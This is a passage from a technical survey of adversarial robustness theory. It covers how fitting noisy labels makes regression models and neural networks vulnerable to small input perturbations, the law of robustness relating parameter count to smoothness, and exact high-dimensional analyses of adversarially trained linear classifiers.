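The order of limits therefore matters here too. If n goes to infinity first, a network of fixed size can't fit all the noise and can at best approximate f\*. Widening it afterwards improves the approximation. If width and training time go to infinity first, the network fits the noise at every n, and its adversarial risk grows with n. Bortolussi and colleagues use this second order.

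When the labels are noise-free, an exact fit does little harm in this setting. The true function f\* passes through every training point, so the minimum-norm interpolant's norm can't exceed that of f\*, provided f\* is smooth enough to have a finite kernel norm. The bound on local variation from the early-stopping proof then limits the attacker's gain to the order of ε².

### How close a fit is too close?

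Few networks fit their labels exactly, and not every attacker can reach another training point. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, covered both cases with a bound for every possible method, not just neural networks. They allow the fit to miss each label by up to a slack δ. For Gaussian noise, such a fit pays an additional risk of the order of

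$$\int_{[0,1]^d}\mathbb E\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx ,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. They also constructed interpolants that achieve the resulting rate, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant.

If δ is at most a fixed multiple of σ, the additional risk depends on the number of training points in the ball of radius ε. When nε^d is much smaller than 1, the additional risk is about nε^d, the chance that the ball contains any training point. It becomes a constant when nε^d is about 1 and grows like log(nε^d) when nε^d is large. The additional risk disappears if δ exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n). However, the largest noise value in the sample also grows like √(log n), so such a fit can leave practically all the noise unfitted.

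For a neural network, Peng and Yang prove that the damage occurs if the mean squared training error is below a constant times σ²/n. With a million samples, that threshold is about a millionth of the noise variance, and many trained networks don't fit that closely. But the mechanism doesn't require the network to fit every point. If a network fitted a random half of the noisy labels, the attacker would have half as many points to choose from, which would lower the largest squared noise available by only about 1.4σ².

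Dimension matters much more. In a 20-dimensional cube with 50,000 evenly spread samples, a ball needs a radius of about 0.7 times the side of the cube to contain one training point on average. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and, by the higher of Salvatore and colleagues' estimates, about 20 dimensions. An invisible change to a photograph won't turn it into another training image, so this mechanism can't explain why image classifiers are vulnerable. It is more relevant to regression with a few input variables and a lot of data.

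### Experiments with few dimensions

Peng and Yang simulated the effect in one dimension, with inputs spread evenly from −2 to 2 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. They compared two versions of local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the training points near each input. The ordinary version smooths out the noise, while the interpolating version weights each training point so heavily in its own neighbourhood that the curve passes through it. When f\*(x) = x³ − x and n = 80, the two had similar errors without an attack, 0.072 and 0.093. An attack with ε = 0.05 raised the ordinary version's error to 0.158 and the interpolating version's to 0.827.

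For f\*(x) = x + cos 3x and ε = 0.1, they also varied the number of samples. The average number of training points within reach is n/20, so the mechanism predicts the interpolating version's risk without any fitted constants:

| Samples | Points within reach | Expected worst squared noise | Measured risk, interpolating | Measured risk, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.233 | 0.191 |
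| 300 | 15 | 2.23 | 2.246 | 0.121 |

The agreement is partly luck, because the prediction ignores the slope of f\* and random variation in the number of points within reach. It is still strong evidence for the mechanism, and the two methods respond to more data in opposite ways.

They then trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 training examples. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under attacks that could change each input by up to a tenth of its range, the error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. When the network used all seven predictors, the attacks did relatively less damage, as expected in a higher dimension. This experiment is weaker evidence about noise, because longer training can make a network steeper for reasons other than noise.

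Hou and colleagues computed the exact infinite-width predictions over training time for two synthetic data sets (d = 1 and d = 5) and one of measurements from diabetes patients (d = 10). On all three, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose. It rose steeply for d = 1 but levelled off for the other two.

The five-dimensional experiment supports early stopping, but it doesn't test the logarithmic law. A ball of the largest radius, ε = 0.05, contains on average 0.0007 of the 400 training points. The attacker almost never reaches a training point, so the rise must come from errors between them.

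Hou and colleagues also trained a real network with 100,000 hidden neurons on ten noisy points in one dimension. Its output was a smooth curve at the best stopping time but had sharp peaks at the noisy points by the end of training. They tried to repair fully trained predictors by computing the output at randomly shifted inputs, discarding the extreme values, and averaging the rest. This kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other two data sets.

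### Accurate on average but full of spikes

An interpolant can be very accurate on ordinary test points and still be vulnerable. Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its ordinary test error still approaches the lowest possible value. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proved that very wide ReLU networks in the kernel regime don't overfit benignly in a fixed dimension. If they fit the noise, their error relative to f\* stays above a constant times σ², even without an attacker, because the noise at each training point distorts the function in the region around that point.

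They solved this by changing the kernel. They add a very narrow spike of height ρ to an ordinary smooth kernel k̃. Two different training points are too far apart for the spike to connect them, so on the training set it only adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix. The coefficients of the interpolant are then almost exactly those of ridge regression:

$$\alpha=\big(\tilde k(X,X)+\rho I\big)^{-1}y .$$

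Away from the training points, the spikes vanish, leaving the smooth ridge prediction k̃(x, X)α. At training point i, the spike adds ραᵢ, which is the difference between the label and the ridge prediction. The function therefore fits every noisy label exactly while remaining smooth almost everywhere else. If ρ and the width of the spikes shrink at suitable rates as n grows, the ordinary error relative to f\* goes to zero at nearly the best possible rate.

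The same idea works for neural networks if we add a small, fast oscillation to the activation function. Haas and colleagues trained a network with 20,000 hidden neurons and the activation ReLU(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4) on 15 noisy points from a circle. The network fitted all 15 labels and had nearly the lowest possible test error, whereas an ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully.

An attacker can still move a test point onto a spike. Hou and colleagues proved that the adversarial risk of such a kernel, with spikes of width n^(−3/d), also grows at least as fast as log(nε^d). With a million samples in two dimensions, each spike is about a billionth wide, and together they cover about three trillionths of the unit square. A random test point will almost never land on a spike, but an attacker with ε = 0.01 has about 314 within reach.

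The spikes are hard to find. At a distance of 0.001, a spike has shrunk to e^(−1,000,000) of its height, so its gradient is zero in computer arithmetic and PGD can't follow it. An attacker who knows the training inputs could go straight to the spikes, but to an attacker without that knowledge, the function would look robust because of gradient masking, even though its adversarial risk is large.

### Fitted noise in high dimensions

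In high dimensions, an attacker can't usually reach another training point, but fitted noise can do harm in a different way. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression in which the input dimension can be much larger than n. For a linear model with weights ŵ, an ℓ₂ attack of radius ε can change the output by ε‖ŵ‖, so

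$$\text{adversarial risk}\;\ge\;\text{ordinary risk}+\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat w\|^2 .$$

Suppose the n training inputs vary strongly in a few directions and slightly, with variance v, in D others, where D is much larger than n. The parts of the inputs that lie in the D weak directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each has squared length about Dv. The model can therefore fit the noise in each label separately, using the weak part of that input. If the noise has variance σ², this adds about nσ²/(Dv) to the squared length of the weights, but only about nσ²/D to the ordinary risk.

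For example, let n = 1,000, D = 100,000, v = 1/100,000 and σ = 1. The weak part of an input has length about 1. Fitting the noise adds only 0.01 to the ordinary risk, but it adds about 1,000 to the squared length of the weights. An attack with ε = 0.1 raises the squared error by at least 10, while a random change of the same length raises it by about 0.0001. The noise is harmless on average because it is spread over many directions, but an attacker can use all of them at once.

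Hao and Zhang proved that whenever overfitting is benign and the noise isn't too small, the ordinary risk of the minimum-norm fit goes to zero as n grows, while its adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed ε. Without noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights, so their norm can't be larger. This again means that the noise causes the vulnerability.

A ridge penalty shortens the weights. Under additional conditions, however, any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the ordinary risk larger than that of the unpenalised fit by a factor that goes to infinity. Hao and Zhang conclude that the two risks can't both be small. But the unpenalised fit's ordinary risk goes to zero, so a penalised model could still become accurate, just more slowly.

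They extended the divergence result to two-layer networks in the kernel regime whose input dimension is much larger than n and whose width is much larger than the square of that dimension. Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions about the true function effectively reduce this network to a linear model. The example is still relevant to images, which also vary only slightly in most directions, but the weakness would arise this way only if the labels were noisy.

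### Adversarial training for too long

Adversarial training doesn't always prevent these problems, even though it penalises a network for changing its output near the training points. Robustness on new data often declines after a certain point in adversarial training, an effect called robust overfitting. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) uses the kernel regime to explain this effect.

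They let the attacker follow the gradient of the squared loss for a fixed time, instead of imposing a fixed radius. Let r(t) be the list of the network's errors on the unattacked training inputs at training time t. In their linear approximation, the attack multiplies these errors by a matrix A(t), which depends on the strength of the attack. The network after unlimited training is then

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\int_0^\infty A(t)\,r(t)\,dt ,$$

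where f₀ is the untrained network and Θ is the tangent kernel. If training eventually removes all the errors, the output at the training inputs must equal y. This forces the integral to be Θ(X, X)⁻¹(f₀(X) − y), whatever A(t) was. The result is exactly the function that ordinary training produces. The attacks change the route, so a network that stops early can be more robust, but the benefit fades as training continues.

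This conclusion depends on how the theory models the attack. The gradient of the squared loss shrinks with the remaining error, so the attack weakens as the fit improves unless its strength is increased to compensate. In standard adversarial training, PGD can use the full radius ε even when the error is very small. The benefit may therefore disappear less completely in real networks than the theory predicts.

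Fu and Wang also designed a method that optimises the effect of the attacks directly instead of letting it fade. With it, infinitely wide networks became about as robust as adversarially trained finite ones. Without such a change, adversarial training in this model ends at an exact fit to the labels. If the labels are noisy and the dimension is fixed, the logarithmic bound applies to that fit too, so adversarial training would also have to stop early.

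## How many parameters does a smooth fit require?

In high dimensions, training samples are usually far apart, so a function can pass through all of them, noise included, without being steep anywhere. A network may still have too few parameters to represent such a function. According to the law of robustness, fitting n noisy samples in d dimensions takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

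A smooth fit here means one with a small Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If Lip(f) = L, an attack of ℓ₂ radius ε changes the output by at most Lε. A function that fits labels of ±1 exactly therefore keeps the right sign within a distance 1/L of every training point. Inputs in this section have length about 1 unless stated otherwise, so with L = 10 an attacker has to change a training input by at least 10% of its length to flip the sign.

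### One neuron per sample

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered n random points on the unit sphere with random labels of ±1. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons has about md weights, so by counting equations we would expect n/d neurons to be enough to fit the labels, and they are. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that every such network that fits the data satisfies

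$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;c\,\sqrt{\frac nm}$$

for some constant c, with high probability. With n/d neurons, the Lipschitz constant would be at least of order √d. Keeping it constant as d grows would take about n neurons, one for each sample.

One neuron per data point is enough. Neuron i can output 10yᵢ·max(xᵢ·x − 0.9, 0), which equals yᵢ at xᵢ and zero outside a small cap around it. In high dimensions the caps don't overlap, so the slope never exceeds 10. This network is just a lookup table, yet the conjecture implies that no network with far fewer neurons can be as smooth.

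With fewer neurons, each has to fit about n/m samples. Random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the shortest vector w with w·xᵢ = 1 for n/m of them is roughly their sum, and its length is about √(n/m). The conjectured rate comes from this argument, which isn't a proof because a network could divide the fitting among its neurons more efficiently. Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when n is about as large as d.

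### The general bound

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound for almost any model with p parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and consist of a true function plus noise of variance σ². Write η (no longer the step size) for the margin by which the mean squared training error falls below σ². A positive η means that the model has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every function in the class that achieves this margin satisfies

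$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. If the noise level is constant, this is η√(nd/p). A network with one hidden layer has p ≈ md, which gives the conjectured √(n/m).

The theorem has two further conditions. The parameters may grow at most polynomially with n and d, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. For every function with Lipschitz constant L,

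$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)} .$$

Inputs spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition, and so do Gaussian inputs. The theorem also allows a mixture of such distributions, so each class can form its own cluster.

### Why a small class can't fit noise smoothly

Let g be the true function and zᵢ the noise in label i. The training error expands to

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2+\frac2n\sum_i z_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

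The first term is about σ², the last term can't be negative, and g is uncorrelated with the noise. The error can therefore fall to σ² − η only if f correlates with the noise, with the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) at least about η/2.

Suppose that we choose f before we see the data. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) typically differs from its mean by only about L/√d. The mean itself contributes almost nothing to the correlation, because the noise averages out. What remains is an average of n independent terms of size σL/√d, which is typically about σL/√(nd). The probability that it reaches η/2 is roughly

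$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta^2nd}{8\sigma^2L^2}\Big).$$

With n = d = 1,000, σ = L = 1 and η = 0.5, this is about e^(−31,000).

Training chooses f after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover every function in the class. There are infinitely many, but if the parameters are bounded, a finite grid of parameter settings approximates them all. The grid has about e^(p log A) points, where A depends on the size of the parameters and the required precision. The probability that at least one function on the grid fits the noise is at most the number of grid points times the probability for a single function. In the example, this product stays tiny unless p log A is at least about 31,000. Solving the same condition for L gives the general bound.

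The theorem fails without its bound on the parameters, since a single number with enough digits could encode an entire function. Bubeck and Sellke showed this by constructing a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2). It can fit three quarters of n random labels, even when n is as large as 2^d/100. For n this large, the theorem with p = 1 would require a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd), which is exponentially large in d. The construction has no practical use because nobody can write down its activation function explicitly.

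This bound cannot be improved in general, except by logarithmic factors. A model with n(d + 1) parameters can store the d coordinates and the label of each of the n training samples, and put a smooth bump around each point. If the number of parameters p is smaller, the model can first project the inputs onto about p/n dimensions, which gives a Lipschitz constant of about √(nd/p).

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

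Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, who had adversarially trained networks of different sizes on 60,000 digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. Digits vary in far fewer than 784 directions, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension between 15 and 150. This puts nd between 0.9 and 9 million, which is much closer to the sizes of the robust networks than the 60,000 parameters we get by counting equations.

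For ImageNet, which has 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 numbers in an image. The law would then require 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks were too small.

The table gives √(nd/p) for these cases, leaving out η and the unknown constants. For MNIST, the smaller network has 200,000 parameters and the larger has 3 million; for ImageNet, they have 100 million and 1 billion.

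| Data set | Assumed dimension | nd | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 0.9 million | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| MNIST | 150 | 9 million | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 560 million | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 28 billion | 17 | 5.3 |

The ImageNet conclusion depends almost entirely on the dimension of the data. Bubeck and Sellke cite a published estimate of about 40. With that value, the largest robust networks of 2021 already had enough parameters. They argue that the relevant dimension may be higher, because data squeezed into a small region concentrate as if they had more dimensions. They call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while the theorem relates training error to ℓ₂ slopes. Nobody knows what value of σ² to use for digits, either.

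### When n or p grows

If p stays fixed and n grows, the bound rises as √n, so more data can force a model that fits the noise to become steeper, but only up to a point. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves that beating the noise level by η takes at least about η²n parameters, up to logarithms. When p is about η²n, the bound η√(nd/p) is about √d. With still more data, no function in the class can beat the noise level by η, so the theorem no longer applies.

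If n stays fixed and p grows past nd, the bound falls below 1 and gives no information, because any function that takes the values +1 and −1 on the unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The law therefore places no restriction on the network when width goes to infinity before the number of samples, as in the theory of Bortolussi and colleagues.

A network can be overparametrised in the usual sense and still be constrained by the bound. With 100 parameters per sample and d = 3,072, the network can easily fit any labels, but √(nd/p) is 5.5. If the effective dimension of the images is only 20, using that for d lowers the value to 0.45.

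### Networks with weights of any size

The 2020 conjecture has no limit on the weights, so the general theorem didn't settle it. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) also covers only bounded weights. In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to one logarithm for all piecewise-linear activations, including ReLU:

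$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;c\,\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\,\log(C\,m\,n\,d/\eta)}} .$$

With unbounded weights, no finite grid of weight settings covers the class. Shmalo's proof uses a grid of functions instead, which works because a smooth ReLU network can't make real use of huge weights. Each hidden neuron folds the function along a hyperplane, where the neuron switches on. Choose a point on one fold that lies on no other fold. Close to this point, every other neuron is either off or linear, so

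$$f(x)=\text{a linear function}+\alpha\,\max(s,0),$$

where s is the signed distance from the fold. If the slope across the fold is β on one side, it is β + α on the other. Both must lie between −L and L, so α can't exceed 2L in size. This is the rigidity lemma: kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel.

Two neurons that fold the function along the same hyperplane can have large coefficients that cancel, such as a million and minus a million, but one can merge them into a single neuron without changing the function. If they fold it along slightly different hyperplanes, the function is extremely steep between the two, which a small L rules out. After merging, the remaining coefficients are bounded, and the earlier finite-grid argument applies.

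The lemma fails on a circle, where a fold consists of only two points. Other folds can pass through the same points, so large kinks can cancel. Shmalo's theorem for points on a sphere therefore assumes at least three dimensions. The lemma also fails for smooth activations, because the difference (φ(z + h) − φ(z))/h of two smooth neurons stays bounded and smooth as h shrinks, while the weights grow like 1/h.

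For smooth activations, the conjecture remains open at most widths. Shmalo proved it for a single neuron with any Lipschitz activation, and for two or three neurons in certain ranges of n and d. Nobody knows whether the logarithm is necessary. It is also unclear whether networks with one hidden layer can reach the rate √(n/m) when m is much smaller than n.

In a small numerical check, Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions while penalising steepness. With 24, 96 and 384 neurons, the estimated Lipschitz constants were 5.5, 4.9 and 4.8, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The law allows a much smoother fit with the extra neurons, but training didn't produce one. Smoother fits may still exist, because the penalty was only a proxy for the Lipschitz constant.

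### Data with heavier tails, and classifiers

Isoperimetry requires Gaussian-type tails, which many simple distributions lack. Peter extended the law to log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm. Their tails may fall off only exponentially, like those of the Laplace distribution. The bound keeps its form if p log A is at most about 61n, where A is similar to the one before. If log A is 20, this allows up to about three parameters per sample.

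For larger models, Peter's bound drops to about η√d·n/(p log A), so it stops restricting the model at about n√d parameters instead of nd, ignoring η and logarithms. Peter also constructed log-concave data for which this loss actually occurs, though only when p log A is more than 2²⁸ times n. For general log-concave data, published estimates of how strongly the data concentrate weaken the bound by a further factor of √(log d). A proof of the KLS conjecture, which concerns this concentration, removes that factor. Bizeul and colleagues announced one in 2026.

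*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of order η√(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for inputs in a unit ball, without any assumption about how the inputs concentrate. The factor √d disappears because, without such an assumption, a function with Lipschitz constant L may vary by about L over the data instead of L/√d. A smooth fit may therefore need only about n parameters for some distributions.

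For a classifier that outputs only a label, the Lipschitz constant isn't meaningful, because the output jumps at the decision boundary. Using the score behind the label doesn't help, since multiplying it by 100 changes its Lipschitz constant but none of the decisions. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore measure class stability S(f), the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite set of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of their number. A network with 8-bit weights has p ≈ 5.5 per weight. If a classifier's training error is at least η below the lowest true error in the set, then

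$$S(f)\;<\;\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\eta}}\right\}$$

with high probability, where K is a constant. With p ≈ n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d, and a distance that doesn't shrink with d again requires p of order nd.

Having that many parameters doesn't guarantee that a useful classifier will be stable. If the data fill a single sphere and each class occupies a sizable share of it, concentration of measure keeps the average distance at order 1/√d for any p. On such data, a classifier can be highly stable only if it gives nearly every input the same label, apart from small pockets around some training points. The result is more informative when each class has its own well-separated cluster. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks were more stable.

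### Noise and worst-case slopes

Without label noise, the law gives no lower bound. If the true function is smooth and belongs to the class, it fits every sample with the same small Lipschitz constant, however large n is. The law also gives no lower bound for a model whose training stops at the noise level, since its η is zero. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that σ² could stand for the hard part of a learning problem, such as the last few per cent of errors on MNIST, but they haven't proved a version of the law for that case.

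The law also doesn't imply by itself that typical test inputs are vulnerable, because the Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Its steep parts may be as rare as the narrow spikes that Haas and colleagues added to a smooth kernel.

The law also doesn't explain steep slopes off the data manifold. For some curved manifolds, Bubeck and Sellke show that d can be replaced by the manifold's own dimension k, so the law doesn't depend on the codimension. In the plane example, F₊ has two parameters and fits any number of noise-free samples, so the law doesn't apply to it, but it still has a normal slope of 7.07.

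### Enough parameters, but still not robust

Having more than nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) proved that it fails to do so for random features, networks with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights are random and only the output weights are trained. They measured sensitivity at a random test input z as ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖, the slope scaled by the input's length. The Lipschitz constant, by contrast, describes the worst input.

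If the labels are noisy, the activation's average slope under Gaussian inputs isn't zero, and n is well below d^(3/2), the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the network has. The law of robustness can't account for this lower bound, because its own bound, √(nd/p), goes to zero as neurons are added.

A rough calculation explains the slope. With very many random features, the kernel contains a term proportional to x·x′, as in linear regression, and the other terms act much like a ridge penalty. The model therefore fits part of the noise with a linear function, whose sensitivity is about √n when n is below d and about d/√n when n is above d. At n = d^(3/2), the edge of the theorem's range, d/√n equals n^(1/6).

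An even activation, such as z², has no linear part. For such activations, Bombari and colleagues proved that a finite-width model in the kernel regime has a sensitivity of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors, so about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. In their experiments with random features on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, sensitivity was also much higher with the hyperbolic tangent than with z².

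The result for random features also limits what Bayesian averaging can achieve. With infinitely many neurons, the trained random-features model is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. Averaging cancels the model's gradient normal to a flat data manifold, but it doesn't remove the slope in this calculation, which comes from fitting noise along directions in which the data vary.

### A bound that no number of parameters removes

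Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to every function, whatever its number of parameters. If the inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit ball, with d at least 3, a fit that beats the noise level by η satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\eta\,n^{1/d}.$$

The test error can't be lower than σ², so such a fit has a gap of at least η between test and training error. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, this gap is at most of order L·n^(−1/d), because n samples leave holes about n^(−1/d) wide in the ball. Together these give the bound, which agrees with the fact that the Lipschitz constant of exact fits diverges in fixed dimension, where more samples put conflicting noisy labels closer together.

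The growth is fast only in low dimensions. For example, n^(1/d) is 100 for a million samples with d = 3, but 1.7 for 50,000 samples with d = 20. The constants in the proof are also very loose. For a million samples in three dimensions, the proven bound is below 0.06 even with η = 1, and nearly five billion samples are needed for the bound to exceed 1. The theorem therefore shows the direction of the effect but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size. It also explains why Bubeck and Sellke's smooth construction with n(d + 1) parameters can't work for every n. As n grows, the samples eventually get too close together for the bumps not to overlap.

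### From steepness to errors on new data

Robust accuracy concerns attacked test inputs, whereas the law relates training error to steepness. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, worked on it. Let the unattacked training error be σ² − η. An attack of radius ε on the training inputs can raise the mean squared error to at most (√(σ² − η) + Lε)², while the error on attacked test inputs is at least σ². Hence

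$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta}+L\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

With σ² = 1, η = 0.5 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.35. A smooth function that fits noise can therefore look much more robust on its training data than on new data.

More and colleagues again derived a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d) from this gap. They then restricted the analysis to functions whose squared loss under attack is small on average, and obtained a bound that depends on ε. This second bound levels off at (σ − √(σ² − η))/ε as the number of samples grows, which is 0.29/ε in the example. The n^(1/d) bound holds for all functions, so it still applies to these, and it keeps growing as n increases.

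Their bounds show that fitting noise creates a gap between robust training and test error. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so they don't show that a larger network would have a smaller gap.

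## What is the limit when samples, dimension and parameters grow in proportion?

The law of robustness gives only a lower bound on steepness. For some simple models, we can calculate the adversarial error exactly if the number of samples n, the input dimension d and the number of parameters p all go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed. In this proportional limit, the error depends on the ratios n/d and p/n, so we can vary one and hold the other fixed.

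The calculation is possible because the error of a linear model depends on its weights only through a few averages over many coordinates, and random fluctuations in these averages vanish as d grows. For example, let the inputs x be standard Gaussian vectors, let the true label be y = sign(w\*·x), and classify new inputs by the sign of ŵ·x, where ŵ is the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ. Each sample adds about 0.8 to ŵ along w\*, so n samples add about 0.8n. Their contributions at right angles to w\* point in random directions and add up to a length of only about √(nd). The cosine of the angle between ŵ and w\* therefore converges to

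$$c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi d/(2n)}},$$

and the error rate converges to arccos(c)/π. With n = d this is 29%, whether d is a thousand or a million.

Most training methods don't lead to such a simple formula. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derives the error of adversarially trained linear classifiers from eight equations in eight unknowns. Simulations with d = 1,000 already agreed well with the solution.

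### Overlap and dual norm

An attack of ℓ_q radius ε can lower y ŵ·x by at most ε‖ŵ‖_{q\*}, where 1/q + 1/q\* = 1. The norm with index q\* is the attacker's dual norm. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The attacked classifier makes a mistake when

$$\frac{y\,\hat w\cdot x}{\|\hat w\|_2}\;<\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\|\hat w\|_{q^*}}{\|\hat w\|_2}.$$

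For Gaussian inputs, the distribution of the left side depends only on the cosine c, also called the overlap. The right side depends only on ε and the ratio of the weights' dual norm to their Euclidean norm.

For ℓ₂ attacks, the right side is ε. Even a classifier with perfect overlap then has an adversarial error of 2Φ(ε) − 1, which is 38% for ε = 0.5. The inputs have length √d, so for d = 784 this attack changes them by only 1.8% of their length.

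### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

A classifier with perfect overlap makes these mistakes only because the attack carries inputs across the true boundary, where the correct label changes. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, exclude such attacks. They call a perturbation consistent if it changes the model's prediction but not the true score, here w\*·x. Consistent perturbations are therefore perpendicular to w\*. One exists for an input x if and only if

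$$\varepsilon\,\min_{\mu}\|\hat w-\mu w^*\|_{q^*}\;\ge\;|\hat w\cdot x| .$$

The minimum removes the part of the weights that lies along the true direction. For ℓ₂ attacks, this lowers the effective radius from ε to ε√(1 − c²).

Their main theorem gives the limiting values of two errors. The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under the worst perturbation that preserves the score. The consistent boundary error counts only those inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. For the simple classifier above and an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, the formulas give the following percentages:

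| Samples per dimension, n/d | Cosine c | Error without attack | Standard robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 33 | 55 | 52 |
| 6.7 | 0.9 | 14 | 41 | 25 |
| 77 | 0.99 | 4.5 | 38 | 7.9 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

More data hardly help by the standard measure once there are about seven samples per dimension. By the consistent measure, the vulnerability approaches zero as n/d grows but stays above zero at any finite ratio, where even the best possible estimator has some misalignment.

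The consistent measure is closer to what people usually mean by an adversarial example in a photograph, but it requires the score to stay fixed, which is stricter than requiring the label to stay fixed. The consistent error is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the standard error is an upper bound.

### More features than the task needs

Vilucchio and colleagues study overparametrisation by separating the variables that determine the label from the features the model receives. The label depends on d latent variables, and the model is a linear classifier with p features. If p exceeds d, the first d features are the latent variables with some noise, and the rest are pure noise. The total strength of the noise stays fixed, so each feature becomes less noisy as p grows. The attacker changes the latent variables.

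They trained adversarially with the best ridge penalty and training radius for each setting. As p/n increased over the range they plotted, the standard robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed nearly constant or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell. The two consistent errors can move in opposite directions because the consistent robust error also includes mistakes made without an attack. Extra features reduced these mistakes by more than they increased the number of correctly classified inputs an attack could flip.

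Vilucchio and colleagues also derive a formula for p/n going to infinity, which predicts that both consistent trends eventually reverse. The reversal is doubtful, because the formula implies that the error without an attack rises to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with their model. As p grows, the noise in the informative features vanishes. With a strong ridge penalty, training approaches the sum of the yᵢxᵢ, which should then have an error of 29% at n = d, as it does on the latent variables.

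Another experiment tested the finite-range trends with a trained ReLU network in place of the linear classifier. The network had 256 hidden neurons and between 1,000 and 16,000 input features, with d = 1,000 and two to four samples per latent dimension. As the number of input features grew, the standard robust error and the consistent boundary error rose, and the consistent robust error fell. The number of neurons stayed fixed, so this experiment shows the effect of adding input features rather than widening the network.

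Tests with images gave less uniform results. Vilucchio and colleagues converted images of zeros and ones from MNIST, and of sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, into 784 random nonlinear features. They fitted a linear classifier to these features and used its outputs as the true labels, because identifying consistent perturbations requires a known labelling rule. The consistent boundary error rose with overparametrisation, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on n/d. The attacks changed the random features instead of the pixels, so the results don't directly measure robustness to altered images.

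### Random features under adversarial training

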